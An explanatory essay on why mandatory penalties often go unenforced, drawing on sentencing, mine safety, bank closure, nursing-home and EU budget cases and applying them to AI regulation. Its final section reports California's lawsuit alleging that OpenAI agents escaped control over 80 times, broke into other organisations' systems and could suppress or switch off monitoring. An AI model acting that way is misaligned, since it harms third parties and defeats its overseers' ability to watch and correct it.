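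English juries had used much the same method in the eighteenth century. From 1713, stealing goods worth 40 shillings or more from a house carried the death penalty. Juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings even when they were obviously worth more, which the jurist William Blackstone called "pious perjury". Avoiding a penalty this way produces a suspicious number of cases just below the threshold. An AI law that applies at $1 billion of damage could lead to similarly low estimates, but a handful of incidents a year would be too few to reveal the pattern.

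Jurors could also refuse to convict at all. In 1830 English bankers, who were frequent victims of forgery, petitioned Parliament to abolish the death penalty for it. They thought a milder punishment would protect them better, because juries would be willing to convict.

A judge can also fail to establish the fact that triggers the penalty. In 1982 Congress offered money to states that adopted a set of drunk-driving laws, including one that required 48 consecutive hours in jail, or ten days of community service, for a second offence within five years. Ross and Foley (1987), in *Judicial Disobedience of the Mandate to Imprison Drunk Drivers*, checked the court and jail records of 238 repeat offenders in New Mexico and 753 in Indiana. Municipal courts in Indiana had no authority to hear such cases but decided between 5% and 10% of them. These courts did not normally look up a driver's record,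 so they treated everyone as a first offender.

Other judges read the law narrowly. Some in New Mexico refused to count an earlier conviction unless the record showed that the driver had a lawyer or knowingly waived the right to one. Ross and Foley accepted that case law supported this reading, so it is hard to say whether those judges were avoiding the law or applying it. But in 10% of the New Mexico cases, judges suspended the entire jail term, which the statute expressly forbade.

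### Cutting the rest of the sentence

A judge can impose the mandatory sentence in full and still cancel most of its effect by shortening the sentence for the underlying crime. Detroit's judges did this in robbery cases, where they would have sent most convicted defendants to prison anyway. One judge explained that if he thought a man deserved seven years, he would probably give him five for the robbery and two for the gun. The court record then shows full compliance with the law, and the reduction is visible only in the total sentence.

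The share of gun robbery defendants whose sentences totalled two years or more barely changed, from 56% before the law to 55% after it. Some did serve longer, since the share with sentences of at least five years rose from 34% to 41%, and a prisoner could not shorten the two years for the gun through good behaviour. Heumann and Loftin stress that their results were tentative because they covered only six months and included only cases that the court had finished quickly. In *Mandatory Sentencing and Firearms Violence* (1983), Loftin, Heumann and McDowall examined the law's effects on both sentencing and crime, and again concluded that it had failed to achieve most of its supporters' goals.

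Even when a judge imposes the full sentence, the offender may not serve all of it. Some jailers counted a few hours on either side of midnight as two days, and others released prisoners with two-day sentences after 30 or 40 hours. Ross and Foley could prove that 45% of the New Mexico offenders had both received and served the required term. Another 25% had received the right sentence, but no record proved that they had served it. The remaining 30% had never received it, so between 30% and 55% escaped the mandatory punishment.

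Indiana did better, with about 70% of repeat offenders serving the required jail term or community service and 14% doing neither. Both states' failure rates may be somewhat too high, because Ross and Foley counted a case as a failure when they could not find the court file.

Offenders can defeat a sanction too. An earlier article by Ross, *The Neutralization of Severe Penalties*, describes a traffic crackdown in which convicted drivers almost automatically lost their licences. Violations of the suspension orders increased, as some drivers apparently kept driving.

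### Why officials avoid the sentence

The evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence on outcomes. Ross and Foley did not expect to find so much disobedience, so they planned no systematic interviews and spoke to judges only when they had the chance. Heumann and Loftin interviewed more carefully, but only in one court.

The motive reported most often is that the sentence seems unjust in the particular case. Legislatures pass drunk-driving laws with fatal crashes in mind, but judges usually see drivers whom the police stopped for weaving and who hurt nobody. One New Mexico judge told Ross and Foley that pressure groups had "stampeded" the legislature and that the courts had to resist. A Detroit defence lawyer described a client who took a gun from his pocket during a quarrel with a neighbour and held it by his side without pointing it. The prosecutors were still prepared to take the case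 to trial, and a conviction would have meant at least two years in prison.

Officials judge such cases against the sentence courts normally impose, which lawyers call the going rate. The going rate for robbery in Detroit was already more than two years, so judges could satisfy the law by dividing the same total sentence differently. Most assault defendants had previously avoided prison, so judges who wanted to preserve the going rate had to acquit them or convict them of a lesser crime.

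*Mandatory Penalties* (Tonry, 1992), an earlier review, describes a similar split across many studies. Short minimum terms for serious crimes often make no difference because courts already impose longer ones, while judges and lawyers often circumvent minimums of five years or more. In the drunk-driving studies, however, many judges avoided a term of only two days. Officials may therefore avoid even a short mandatory sentence if they think the offence deserves less.

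Time also affects whether courts impose a mandatory sentence. One person Heumann and Loftin interviewed in Detroit said a guilty plea took 15 minutes, a bench trial half an hour and a jury trial a day or two. A judge could therefore use a bench trial to spare a defendant two years in prison, in about 15 minutes more than a guilty plea would have taken. One county in New Mexico had no jail of its own and sent none of its offenders to the jail in another county, a round trip of about 100 miles.

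Prosecutors also have reason to drop a mandatory charge in exchange for a guilty plea. The threat of the charge produces pleas only if they can drop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant faces a five-year minimum and has an even chance of conviction at trial, for an expected sentence of two and a half years. If the prosecutor offers one year on a lesser charge, many defendants will accept. If the prosecutor must insist on the five years, the defendant gains nothing by pleading guilty and does better to go to trial. This helps explain why Tonry's 1992 review found that mandatory penalties reduce guilty pleas, even though prosecutors value them for producing pleas.

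Officials who bypass these laws also run little risk. The bodies that supervised judges in New Mexico and Indiana were short of staff and relied on complaints, which offenders had no reason to make about an early release. These bodies were set up to catch bribery and conflicts of interest, and a judge who broke the rule on principle could defend the decision as just in that case.

### The case for mandatory sentences

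*Reconsidering Mandatory Minimum Sentences* (Larkin and Bernick, 2014), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, sets out the arguments on both sides. Defenders say that an elected legislature should decide the minimum punishment a crime deserves, and that without mandatory minimums, hundreds of judges will treat similar offenders differently. They also argue that the threat of a long sentence persuades minor offenders to testify against the leaders of criminal organisations. Critics reply that defendants facing mandatory sentences cooperate at about the same rate as federal defendants in general.

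The defenders can also point to the number of mandatory sentences that courts do impose. The US Sentencing Commission counted 13,604 people whom federal courts sentenced in 2016 for a crime with a mandatory minimum, or 22% of all federal offenders. About two-thirds were drug traffickers. Of all 13,604, some 39% obtained relief from the minimum and received an average of 67 months. The other 61% remained bound by it and received an average of 138 months.

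Federal law explicitly allows most of this relief. A defendant who gives the government substantial help can receive less than the minimum, but only if the prosecutor requests it. A separate "safety valve" lets judges go below the minimum for some nonviolent drug offenders, and Congress extended it to more defendants in 2018. The 61% figure covers only people convicted of a crime with a minimum. It leaves out offenders whose prosecutors never brought that charge or dropped it in a plea bargain, so the share of eligible offenders who receive the full penalty must be lower.

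Later figures show that Michigan's gun law had not fallen out of use. The State Appellate Defender Office (2020), which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer for their appeal, reports that more than a quarter of the state's prisoners in October 2018 had at least one sentence under the law. Nearly 400 were in prison for that offence alone, according to *The Problems of Mandatory Sentencing* (2020), a report by Safe & Just Michigan, which campaigns for changes to the law. These figures do not show how many people avoided the charge.

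Officials may also comply more as they get used to a law. Ross and Foley mention that a second study in Indiana, still under way when they wrote, was finding less noncompliance than in the first year.

### Where the discretion goes

Officials apply these laws to many people, but they keep a good deal of choice over who is punished. The laws bind judges but leave prosecutors free to choose the charge. Cassidy (2014), in *(Ad)ministering Justice*, writes that mandatory sentences have "simply shifted sentencing authority to prosecutors". Cassidy, a law professor who spent about nine years as a prosecutor in Massachusetts, points out that criminal codes overlap, so the same conduct often fits several offences, only some of which carry a minimum sentence.

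Discretion can also move from prosecutors to judges. Heumann and Loftin describe an earlier study by Thomas Church of a county where prosecutors stopped reducing charges for drug sales. Defendants then obtained concessions from judges, who "had little trouble securing pleas". Detroit's prosecutor removed his own office's discretion just as the legislature was limiting that of judges. Close supervision made his assistants comply, but it did not extend to judges, and those who wanted to avoid the law used bench trials to do so.

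Moving discretion from judges to prosecutors makes unequal treatment harder to see. Judges give light sentences in open court, but prosecutors usually give no public reason for deciding not to bring a charge, and courts can rarely review that decision.

Rehavi and Starr (2014) linked federal records from arrest through to sentence, which let them compare people arrested for the same crimes before any prosecutor had chosen a charge. Black defendants received sentences almost 10% longer than comparable white defendants. Prosecutors' initial choice of charge explained most of the difference, so a study that compared only people convicted of the same charge would have missed most of it. The odds that a Black defendant would face a charge with a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times those of a similar white defendant. The records may omit differences between cases that prosecutors could see, so the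 estimate doesn't prove bias in any particular office.

Safe & Just Michigan found that the people serving felony-firearm sentences were overwhelmingly Black men, and that more than half of everyone serving them had been convicted in Wayne County. Its figures offer no comparison with people who committed the same offence but avoided the charge, so they cannot show how much of the disparity came from prosecutors' choices.

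After an AI incident, the official who decides whether the event meets the trigger has a power much like a prosecutor's power to choose the charge. When a California official told legislators that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, he did not say which clause it failed to meet. A mandatory fine or shutdown would make that kind of decision more important, because nothing later in the process could correct it. Unlike most criminal defendants, frontier developers also have the money and lawyers to contest every element of a definition.

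Cassidy proposes that prosecutors publish the grounds on which they may drop a mandatory charge, have a committee approve each decision to drop one, and give the judge written reasons. An AI law could require the same whenever an official decides that an incident does not trigger a mandatory sanction or shutdown. Written reasons would let outsiders compare decisions, but only if someone keeps the records and reads them. One New Mexico county was breaking state law by keeping no jail records, and this came to light only when Ross and Foley visited.

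## Acting when the statute says the regulator must: mines, banks, nursing homes and budgets

Closing a mine, bank or nursing home hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as workers, borrowers or residents, and so would switching off a widely used AI model. Legislators have tried to rule out leniency in mine safety, banking, nursing-home care and public budgets. The results ranged from a sanction that regulators never enforced in 32 years to one they applied largely as written but too late to prevent losses.

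### Mines: a sanction nobody enforced

Under section 104(e) of the US Mine Act of 1977, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Labor Department, must send a notice to any mine operator with a "pattern" of serious safety violations. If inspectors find another serious violation within 90 days of the notice, they must order everyone out of the affected area until the operator fixes the problem. Each later serious violation triggers the same kind of order, until an inspection of the whole mine finds no serious violations.

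Congress left the Labor Department to define a pattern of violations, which took nearly 13 years, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority* (2010). MSHA proposed criteria in 1980, withdrew them in 1985 and issued a final rule in 1990. The rule added two limits that were not in the Act. MSHA would count a violation only once it was final, and an operator could delay that by contesting it. MSHA would also warn the operator and allow time to improve before giving formal notice.

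Unions opposed the first limit, and some commenters on the draft predicted that operators would challenge every serious citation to keep it off the count. Many did. The Center for Effective Government's *A Long Road for Mine Safety Enforcement Reform* describes this as an increasingly popular industry strategy, which helped create a backlog of more than 16,000 cases at the commission that hears mine disputes.

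For almost 17 years after the rule took effect, MSHA's district offices screened mines by their own methods and never put one on pattern status. Most district managers said they had since destroyed the records. After fatal accidents at three mines in early 2006, MSHA's headquarters designed a computer screening based on each mine's violations over two years and ran it five times between 2007 and 2009.

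| Stage | Mines |
|---|---|
| Computer screening flagged the mine | 89 |
| MSHA warned the operator | 68 |
| District manager recommended formal notice | 9 |
| MSHA issued the notice | 1 |
| MSHA enforced it | 0 |

Ten of the 21 mines that received no warning were left out because managers had limited how many mines could be selected. In one round, the head of coal enforcement told districts to select no more than one mine per field office and three per district, because monitoring each mine took a lot of time. Most of the other 11 had closed or recently improved.

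A warned mine could avoid formal notice by cutting its rate of serious violations by 30%, or to the national average. Nine mines missed this target. In three cases, the department's own lawyers downgraded the violations behind the finding after reviewing which citations would survive a challenge, and the commission downgraded them in three more. MSHA gave a new owner more time in one case. In the last two, an administrator decided against a notice because of factors such as staff training and the operators' own safety audits. Many of these decisions were defensible on their own, but together they meant that no mine faced the sanction.

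On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) then discovered that a programming error had left the mine off its latest warning list. An inspector had also taken dust samples there on 15 March, but MSHA didn't finish testing them until two days after the explosion. Even with a correct list, the mine would at first have received only a warning, so the error doesn't prove that the sanction would have saved anyone.

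MSHA accepted the inspector general's recommendations and announced tougher procedures when the audit came out. In April 2011 it put two mines on pattern status, the first to face the sanction since Congress created it. In 2013 it issued a rule removing both limits it had imposed on itself in 1990. The agency could make these changes without Congress because its own regulation had created the obstacles.

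### Banks: a trigger that came too late

During the 1980s, American regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many took bigger risks and lost more. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, 2000) puts the cost to taxpayers at about $124 billion.

Bank regulators had also been lenient. In *Bank Supervision* (1991), GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of banks that were struggling to meet their minimum capital requirements. Capital is the owners' stake in a bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. Regulators had a wide range of measures available but preferred to work informally with the bank's managers. In about half of the cases, this neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the cause of the shortage. Banks were more likely to improve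 when regulators used their strongest powers, and GAO judged that regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37 of the 72 cases.

Congress responded with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, which introduced "prompt corrective action", a series of steps that regulators must take as a bank's capital falls. The table simplifies the thresholds in force in 2008. Most are based on capital as a share of assets weighted by risk, and banks also had to meet other ratios.

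| Category | Capital | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Bank needs FDIC permission to accept deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Regulator must impose further measures, such as a sale of shares or a merger |
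| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less of total assets, unweighted | Regulator must put the bank under outside control within 90 days |

The regulator can miss the 90-day deadline only if the FDIC agrees and they document why another course would be better. An inspector general must also review any bank failure that causes the insurance fund a large loss, so regulators know that someone will examine what they did.

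Regulators largely followed these rules during the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2011) and its counterparts at other agencies concluded in a joint review that regulators had implemented prompt corrective action appropriately. Yet more than 300 banks and savings institutions had failed since 2007, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Every bank that failed after going through the procedure for a capital shortage caused the fund a loss.

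Both reviews blamed the use of capital as the trigger. Capital is a late sign of trouble because a bank's accounts show a loss only when its managers recognise that borrowers won't repay. For example, a hypothetical bank with $100 million in loans and $8 million in capital is already insolvent if borrowers will never repay $10 million of those loans. But its reported capital does not fall to the 2% closure threshold until managers have written off a little over $6 million. Managers have a strong incentive to delay those write-offs, and the bank can go on losing money in the meantime.

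GAO anticipated part of this problem in 1991, when it noted that regulators focused on capital and neglected what caused banks to lose it. It recommended a "tripwire system" tied to specific unsafe practices. Congress required regulators to set safety standards, but it tied mandatory closure to capital. An AI shutdown triggered by deaths or a billion dollars of damage would also come too late.

A regulator can also interfere with the measurement, as happened at IndyMac, a large mortgage lender in California. In the spring of 2008 the bank was about to fall below the 10% threshold for a well-capitalised bank, which would have restricted its use of brokered deposits, an important source of its funding. In May, the western regional director of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let IndyMac count $18 million it had just received from its parent company as if the money had arrived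 by 31 March. The bank's quarterly report therefore showed it as well capitalised.

IndyMac failed on 11 July. The Treasury's inspector general, who revealed the backdating that December, later put the cost to the insurance fund at about $10.7 billion. The $18 million was tiny by comparison, and applying the restriction in May would probably not have saved the bank. But the director had avoided the mandatory step by accepting a false date, without asking for a waiver or refusing to apply the rule. The inspector general found backdated contributions at other savings institutions too. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010.

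### Nursing homes: missed deadlines and a narrow definition

In 1987 Congress tightened the standards for nursing homes that receive money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. State inspectors refer failing homes to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that imposes most of the sanctions. If a home still falls short after three months, CMS must stop paying for new residents. After six months it must end the home's contract, which can force the home to close. Where residents are at risk of death or serious injury, CMS must end the contract within 23 days or appoint a temporary manager.

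The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Home Enforcement* (2006) examined cases in which homes had missed these deadlines. CMS should have ended 55 contracts between 2000 and 2002 but did not end 30 of them. Of those 30 homes, 23 met the standards an average of 17 days after the six-month limit, and the other seven removed the immediate danger within a week of their deadline. Later inspections of all these homes found new violations serious enough for another referral, although waiting a little longer may have looked sensible each time.

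CMS did better at stopping payments. Of 706 cases in 2002 that required this sanction, it acted on time in 58%, late in 14% and not at all in 28%. In 95% of the cases where CMS acted late or not at all, the state had referred the case late. A late referral could prevent the sanction altogether, because CMS had to give 15 days' notice and believed it could not punish a home that met the standards before the notice expired.

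CMS wanted states to refer 95% of these cases on time, but 38 of the 48 states with such cases missed that target in 2002. It lowered the target to 80% in 2003 and dropped one of the conditions in 2004, when only ten states fell short. The states improved less than the drop from 38 to ten suggests, because CMS had made the test easier.

CMS also had a policy of "immediate sanctions" for homes that repeatedly harmed residents. It introduced the policy in 1998, after GAO reported that homes were avoiding sanctions by briefly correcting problems and then relapsing. From January 2000, states had to refer any home where successive inspections each found harm to at least one resident. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007) cites GAO's earlier finding that states failed to refer more than 700 such cases in just over two years.

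Much of this was due to confusion about the policy. Some states and regional offices misunderstood it, and CMS staff misread it when they designed software to identify the cases. The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that states failed to refer 7.6% of cases that required enforcement in the year to June 2003. Difficulty in recognising repeated harm, and referrals that CMS did not recognise as referrals, accounted for 78% of these failures.

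GAO's 2007 report followed 63 nursing homes with poor records in four states. Between 2000 and 2005, inspectors cited them 444 times for harming residents or putting them in immediate danger. Only 69 instances met the policy's definition of repeated harm, and GAO found no record of a sanction in 15 of those. Homes therefore avoided far more sanctions because the definition didn't cover their violations than because regulators failed to impose required sanctions, though some of the 444 citations came from the same inspections.

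One condition for an immediate sanction was that the home had met the standards between the two findings of harm. A home that never corrected its problems therefore might not qualify, even though one that corrected them and relapsed would. Inspectors found harm at a Pennsylvania home in all seven inspections over nine months, with 19 violations at that level, but only two pairs of inspections qualified. CMS officials defended the condition because they feared homes would otherwise be caught in an endless cycle of sanctions.

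Even when a case qualified, "immediate" meant only that CMS had to notify the home at once. The home could avoid a stop on payments by correcting the problem during the 15-day notice period. Fines could start earlier, but a home did not have to pay until its appeal was over. A Michigan home paid a $21,600 fine more than two years after the inspection.

GAO also found that none of the 118 mandatory terminations CMS had imposed on the 63 homes took effect. CMS imposed a termination by notifying the home that its contract would end, and a home that met the standards before the deadline lawfully kept its contract. The 30 failures out of 55 are better evidence that CMS disobeyed the statute, because those homes were already past the deadline.

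The policy may also have discouraged inspectors from recording harm. The share of homes that inspectors cited for serious violations fell from about 28% in 2000 to 17% in 2005. Better care could explain some of the fall, but GAO had found earlier that inspectors were understating serious problems. CMS itself raised the concern that its immediate sanctions policy had made states less willing to cite serious violations. In 2005 the share ranged from 4% in Florida to 44% in Connecticut, and GAO attributed the gap more to inspection practices than to the quality of care.

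CMS agreed in 2007 that homes should not escape sanctions in this way. It took some steps to reduce delays and improve complaint handling, but told GAO in 2015 that it planned no further action. Temporary improvement has also remained a problem. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS's Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes Has Not Yielded Lasting Improvements* finds that most homes that improved enough to leave a programme of extra supervision for the country's worst homes between 2013 and 2022 did not sustain their improvements. CMS rejected a recommendation to rely less on fines and more on sanctions that encourage lasting compliance, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in June 2026 with no action taken.

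### Budgets: governments judging one another

In the European Union, the governments that decide on sanctions for excessive deficits may later face the same sanctions themselves. EU treaties limit a government's annual deficit to 3% of national income, with some exceptions. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added a timetable and required any country using the euro that persistently ignored the limit to make a deposit of up to 0.5% of national income, which would normally become a fine after two years. The European Commission recommended each step, but the Council, made up of national finance ministers, had to approve it.

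France and Germany both exceeded the deficit limit in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the Commission recommended giving each government formal notice to reduce its deficit, the last step before sanctions. The finance ministers, meeting as the Council, did not reach the required majority and instead put both procedures on hold. The Commission took the Council to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2004 that the Council could not suspend the procedures in a way the rules did not provide for. But the court also held that the failure to reach a majority was not a decision it could annul, so the ministers could have blocked the procedures by not voting for the next step.

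Governments loosened the pact in 2005 and tightened it in 2011, after the Greek debt crisis. Under the 2011 rules, a fine recommended by the Commission took effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. A government that had not taken effective action on its deficit faced a fine of 0.2% of national income, but the Commission could recommend reducing or cancelling it in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the government.

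The first test came in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. In 2015, Spain's deficit was about 5% of national income and Portugal's was more than 4%. Both governments asked for leniency. The Commission recommended fines of zero, and the Council agreed in August. The 2011 reform had made it much harder for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission could still recommend no fine. The reform therefore made the Commission's discretion more important, much as mandatory prison sentences take discretion from one official and make another's more important.

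In the pact's first 25 years, no government paid a fine for its deficit. The only fines were for misreported statistics. Spain had to pay €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had concealed health spending, and Austria had to pay €26.8 million in 2018 over false accounts in the state of Salzburg. By comparison, the standard fine that Spain escaped in 2016 would have exceeded €2 billion.

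Two cases can't establish a general rule, but three features made fines for false figures easier to impose. The misconduct was over, so nobody could argue that the government needed more time to comply. Investigators could establish who had supplied the false figures without settling whether a recession had caused the deficit. The fines were also too small to damage either country's economy. A fine for concealing an AI incident would share most of these features, so regulators may find it easier to impose than a shutdown for the incident itself.

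The EU's 2024 reform made sanctions smaller. A fine for failing to act on a deficit can now be up to 0.05% of national income every six months, with a total of no more than 0.5%. Supporters expected smaller fines to be more credible because ministers would have less reason to cancel them.

### Why regulators held back

Avoiding harm to third parties is the best-documented motive. CMS and state officials told GAO they hesitated to end a nursing home's contract because a move could traumatise residents, families wanted a home nearby and there might be no alternative. According to California Healthline's *Nursing Home Oversight Is Lax*, regional staff did not want to displace patients when they believed a home would soon meet the standards. CMS defended this approach after the 2006 audit, saying it would continue to use termination in the way it thought best protected residents.

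GAO checked whether alternatives existed for residents of four of the worst homes. It found between two and 37 other homes within 10 miles of each, although it is not clear how many had free beds. Before an AI incident, a regulator could similarly check whether a hospital or business that uses a model could switch to another one, and how quickly.

Concern for third parties also reduced the size of fines. One CMS official said the agency generally hesitated to impose more than $200 a day because higher fines might bankrupt some homes. The median daily fine for violations that did not put residents in immediate danger was $350 to $500, against a maximum of $3,000. The official admitted the fines were too low to make homes take notice. A home that spent little on care could therefore face a lower fine if its finances were weak.

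Some targets were powerful. France and Germany were the largest economies in the eurozone and had their own votes in the Council. In 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, said France had received leeway over its budget "because it is France". Spain and Portugal also received leniency, so a government did not have to be that powerful to escape a fine. The Commission was also deciding their cases a few weeks after Britain voted to leave the EU, when a fine could have increased hostility to EU institutions.

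Fear of blame is harder to document, because officials rarely admit to it. Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor argue in *Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (1993) that a regulator who cares about his reputation may delay closing a bank, because the closure suggests he supervised it badly. A late trigger strengthens this incentive, since the regulator must then explain why the problem went on for so long. IndyMac fits the theory, but the backdating alone does not show the regional director's motive.

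According to the mine audit, MSHA limited its list because it had too few staff to monitor every mine that qualified, and its lawyers removed findings that they expected operators to challenge. A mandatory sanction can therefore fail if the legislature doesn't fund the staff to enforce it. A regulator with a small technical staff would face the same pressures after an AI incident, particularly if several developers reported incidents at the same time.

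### Where the rules sped regulators up

Mandatory rules made some regulators act sooner. CMS could choose to stop payments to a nursing home soon after an inspection, but 64% of the payment stops it ordered for the 63 homes GAO reviewed were required by law. Without the three-month deadline, CMS might never have imposed many of them.

The immediate sanctions policy shortened the process further. Under it, 60% of CMS's payment stops took effect one to two months after the inspection, compared with at least three months under the ordinary deadline. The share of fines CMS carried out against these homes also rose, from 32% in the late 1990s to 86% in 2003–05. GAO thought the policy might explain part of the increase. Homes still relapsed often, and 18 of the 27 that qualified for immediate sanctions did so more than once.

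Banking is the clearest case of regulators obeying a closure rule. In the 1980s an insolvent savings institution could stay open for years. The 1991 act set a 90-day deadline once a bank's reported capital was nearly gone, and regulators told GAO that the procedure helped them close banks in an orderly way. The FDIC also protects insured deposits and usually arranges for another bank to take over the accounts, so closing a bank did much less harm to its depositors than closing a nursing home could do to its residents. This probably made the deadline easier to obey.

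## Fining an AI developer: the record so far

As of December 2026, no regulator or court is known to have fined a frontier developer under an AI-specific law after an incident. The fines and suspensions AI companies have faced were imposed under privacy, road-safety and consumer-protection rules, and some of these penalties never took effect.

The new laws have had little time to work. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and the EU has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The highest fine under the act is only 30 million won, or about $20,000.

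### California, Brussels and the FTC

California must sue to collect a penalty under SB 53, so a fine would leave a public court record. The state has had at least two occasions to consider a fine. The first came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI said it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public case followed. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which state officials judged to be below the reporting threshold.

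The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted part of this difficulty. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models in the EU. It sent requests for information in August 2026, but no fine had become public by early December. Before fining a company, the Commission must give it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to answer a request or giving misleading information, up to the same limit of 3% of turnover.

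A fine could take about two years, judging by the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under that law, €120 million, in December 2025. At that speed, a case the AI Office opened in August 2026 would end in August 2028.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI laboratories. An FTC official confirmed this at the end of September. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not prompt it. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It first obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

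### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters described the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

The first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments, while it was removing safeguards for its experiments, breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the claim also covers the agents' unauthorised access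 to other organisations' systems.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state act against something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

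The state's complaint alleges that, besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked or entered software databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. One allegation concerns non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

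OpenAI allegedly told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly ignored an instruction and a group of agents that broke into another company could each count as one loss of control. KPBS reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

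The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. The Attorney General served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. KPBS reports a further accusation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

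If these allegations are true, the state still lacked much of the evidence when it sued. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. The lawsuit also lets the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test its models safely. He also wants the company to return money or property it obtained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The complaint asks for civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Its title lists civil penalties and court orders, not the "monetary damages" that some news reports mention. Such penalties go to the government, not to victims such as Hugging Face.

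OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, which conflicts with the state's account of its subpoenas, and would continue to do so.

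The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models, and California has not announced a lawsuit against either. But the law gives the Attorney General discretion over whom to sue, and the Hugging Face attack was larger than any other known incident, which is an ordinary reason for a prosecutor to start with OpenAI.

The state's finances also gave Bonta a reason to hold back. An August report cited by the Los Angeles Times found that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Finance ministers in the EU faced a similar conflict of interest and spared France and Germany. California still sued, which shows that an enforcer can act against a company even when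 its government's budget partly depends on that company, although the case has not yet led to a fine.

### Why the lawsuit does not rely on SB 53

The complaint's cover cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. In a lawsuit for failing to report the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have begun by quoting the state's emergency officials.

SB 53 also has no penalty for losing control of a model. To penalize OpenAI for anything other than a failure to report, the state would have to show that the company broke its published safety framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but to use that allegation under SB 53, it would have to show that those policies were part of the published framework. The law excuses misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in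 the circumstances. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended.

SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, but Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The Unfair Competition Law allows such an order, and nuisance law allows a court to make a defendant remove the danger.

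The older law, the Unfair Competition Law, includes a mandatory sanction. If a court finds a violation in a case brought by the state, it "shall impose a civil penalty for each violation". The judge sets the amount, up to $2,500 per violation, after considering factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's wealth. Bonta did not have to sue, but if he proves his case, the judge must impose a penalty.

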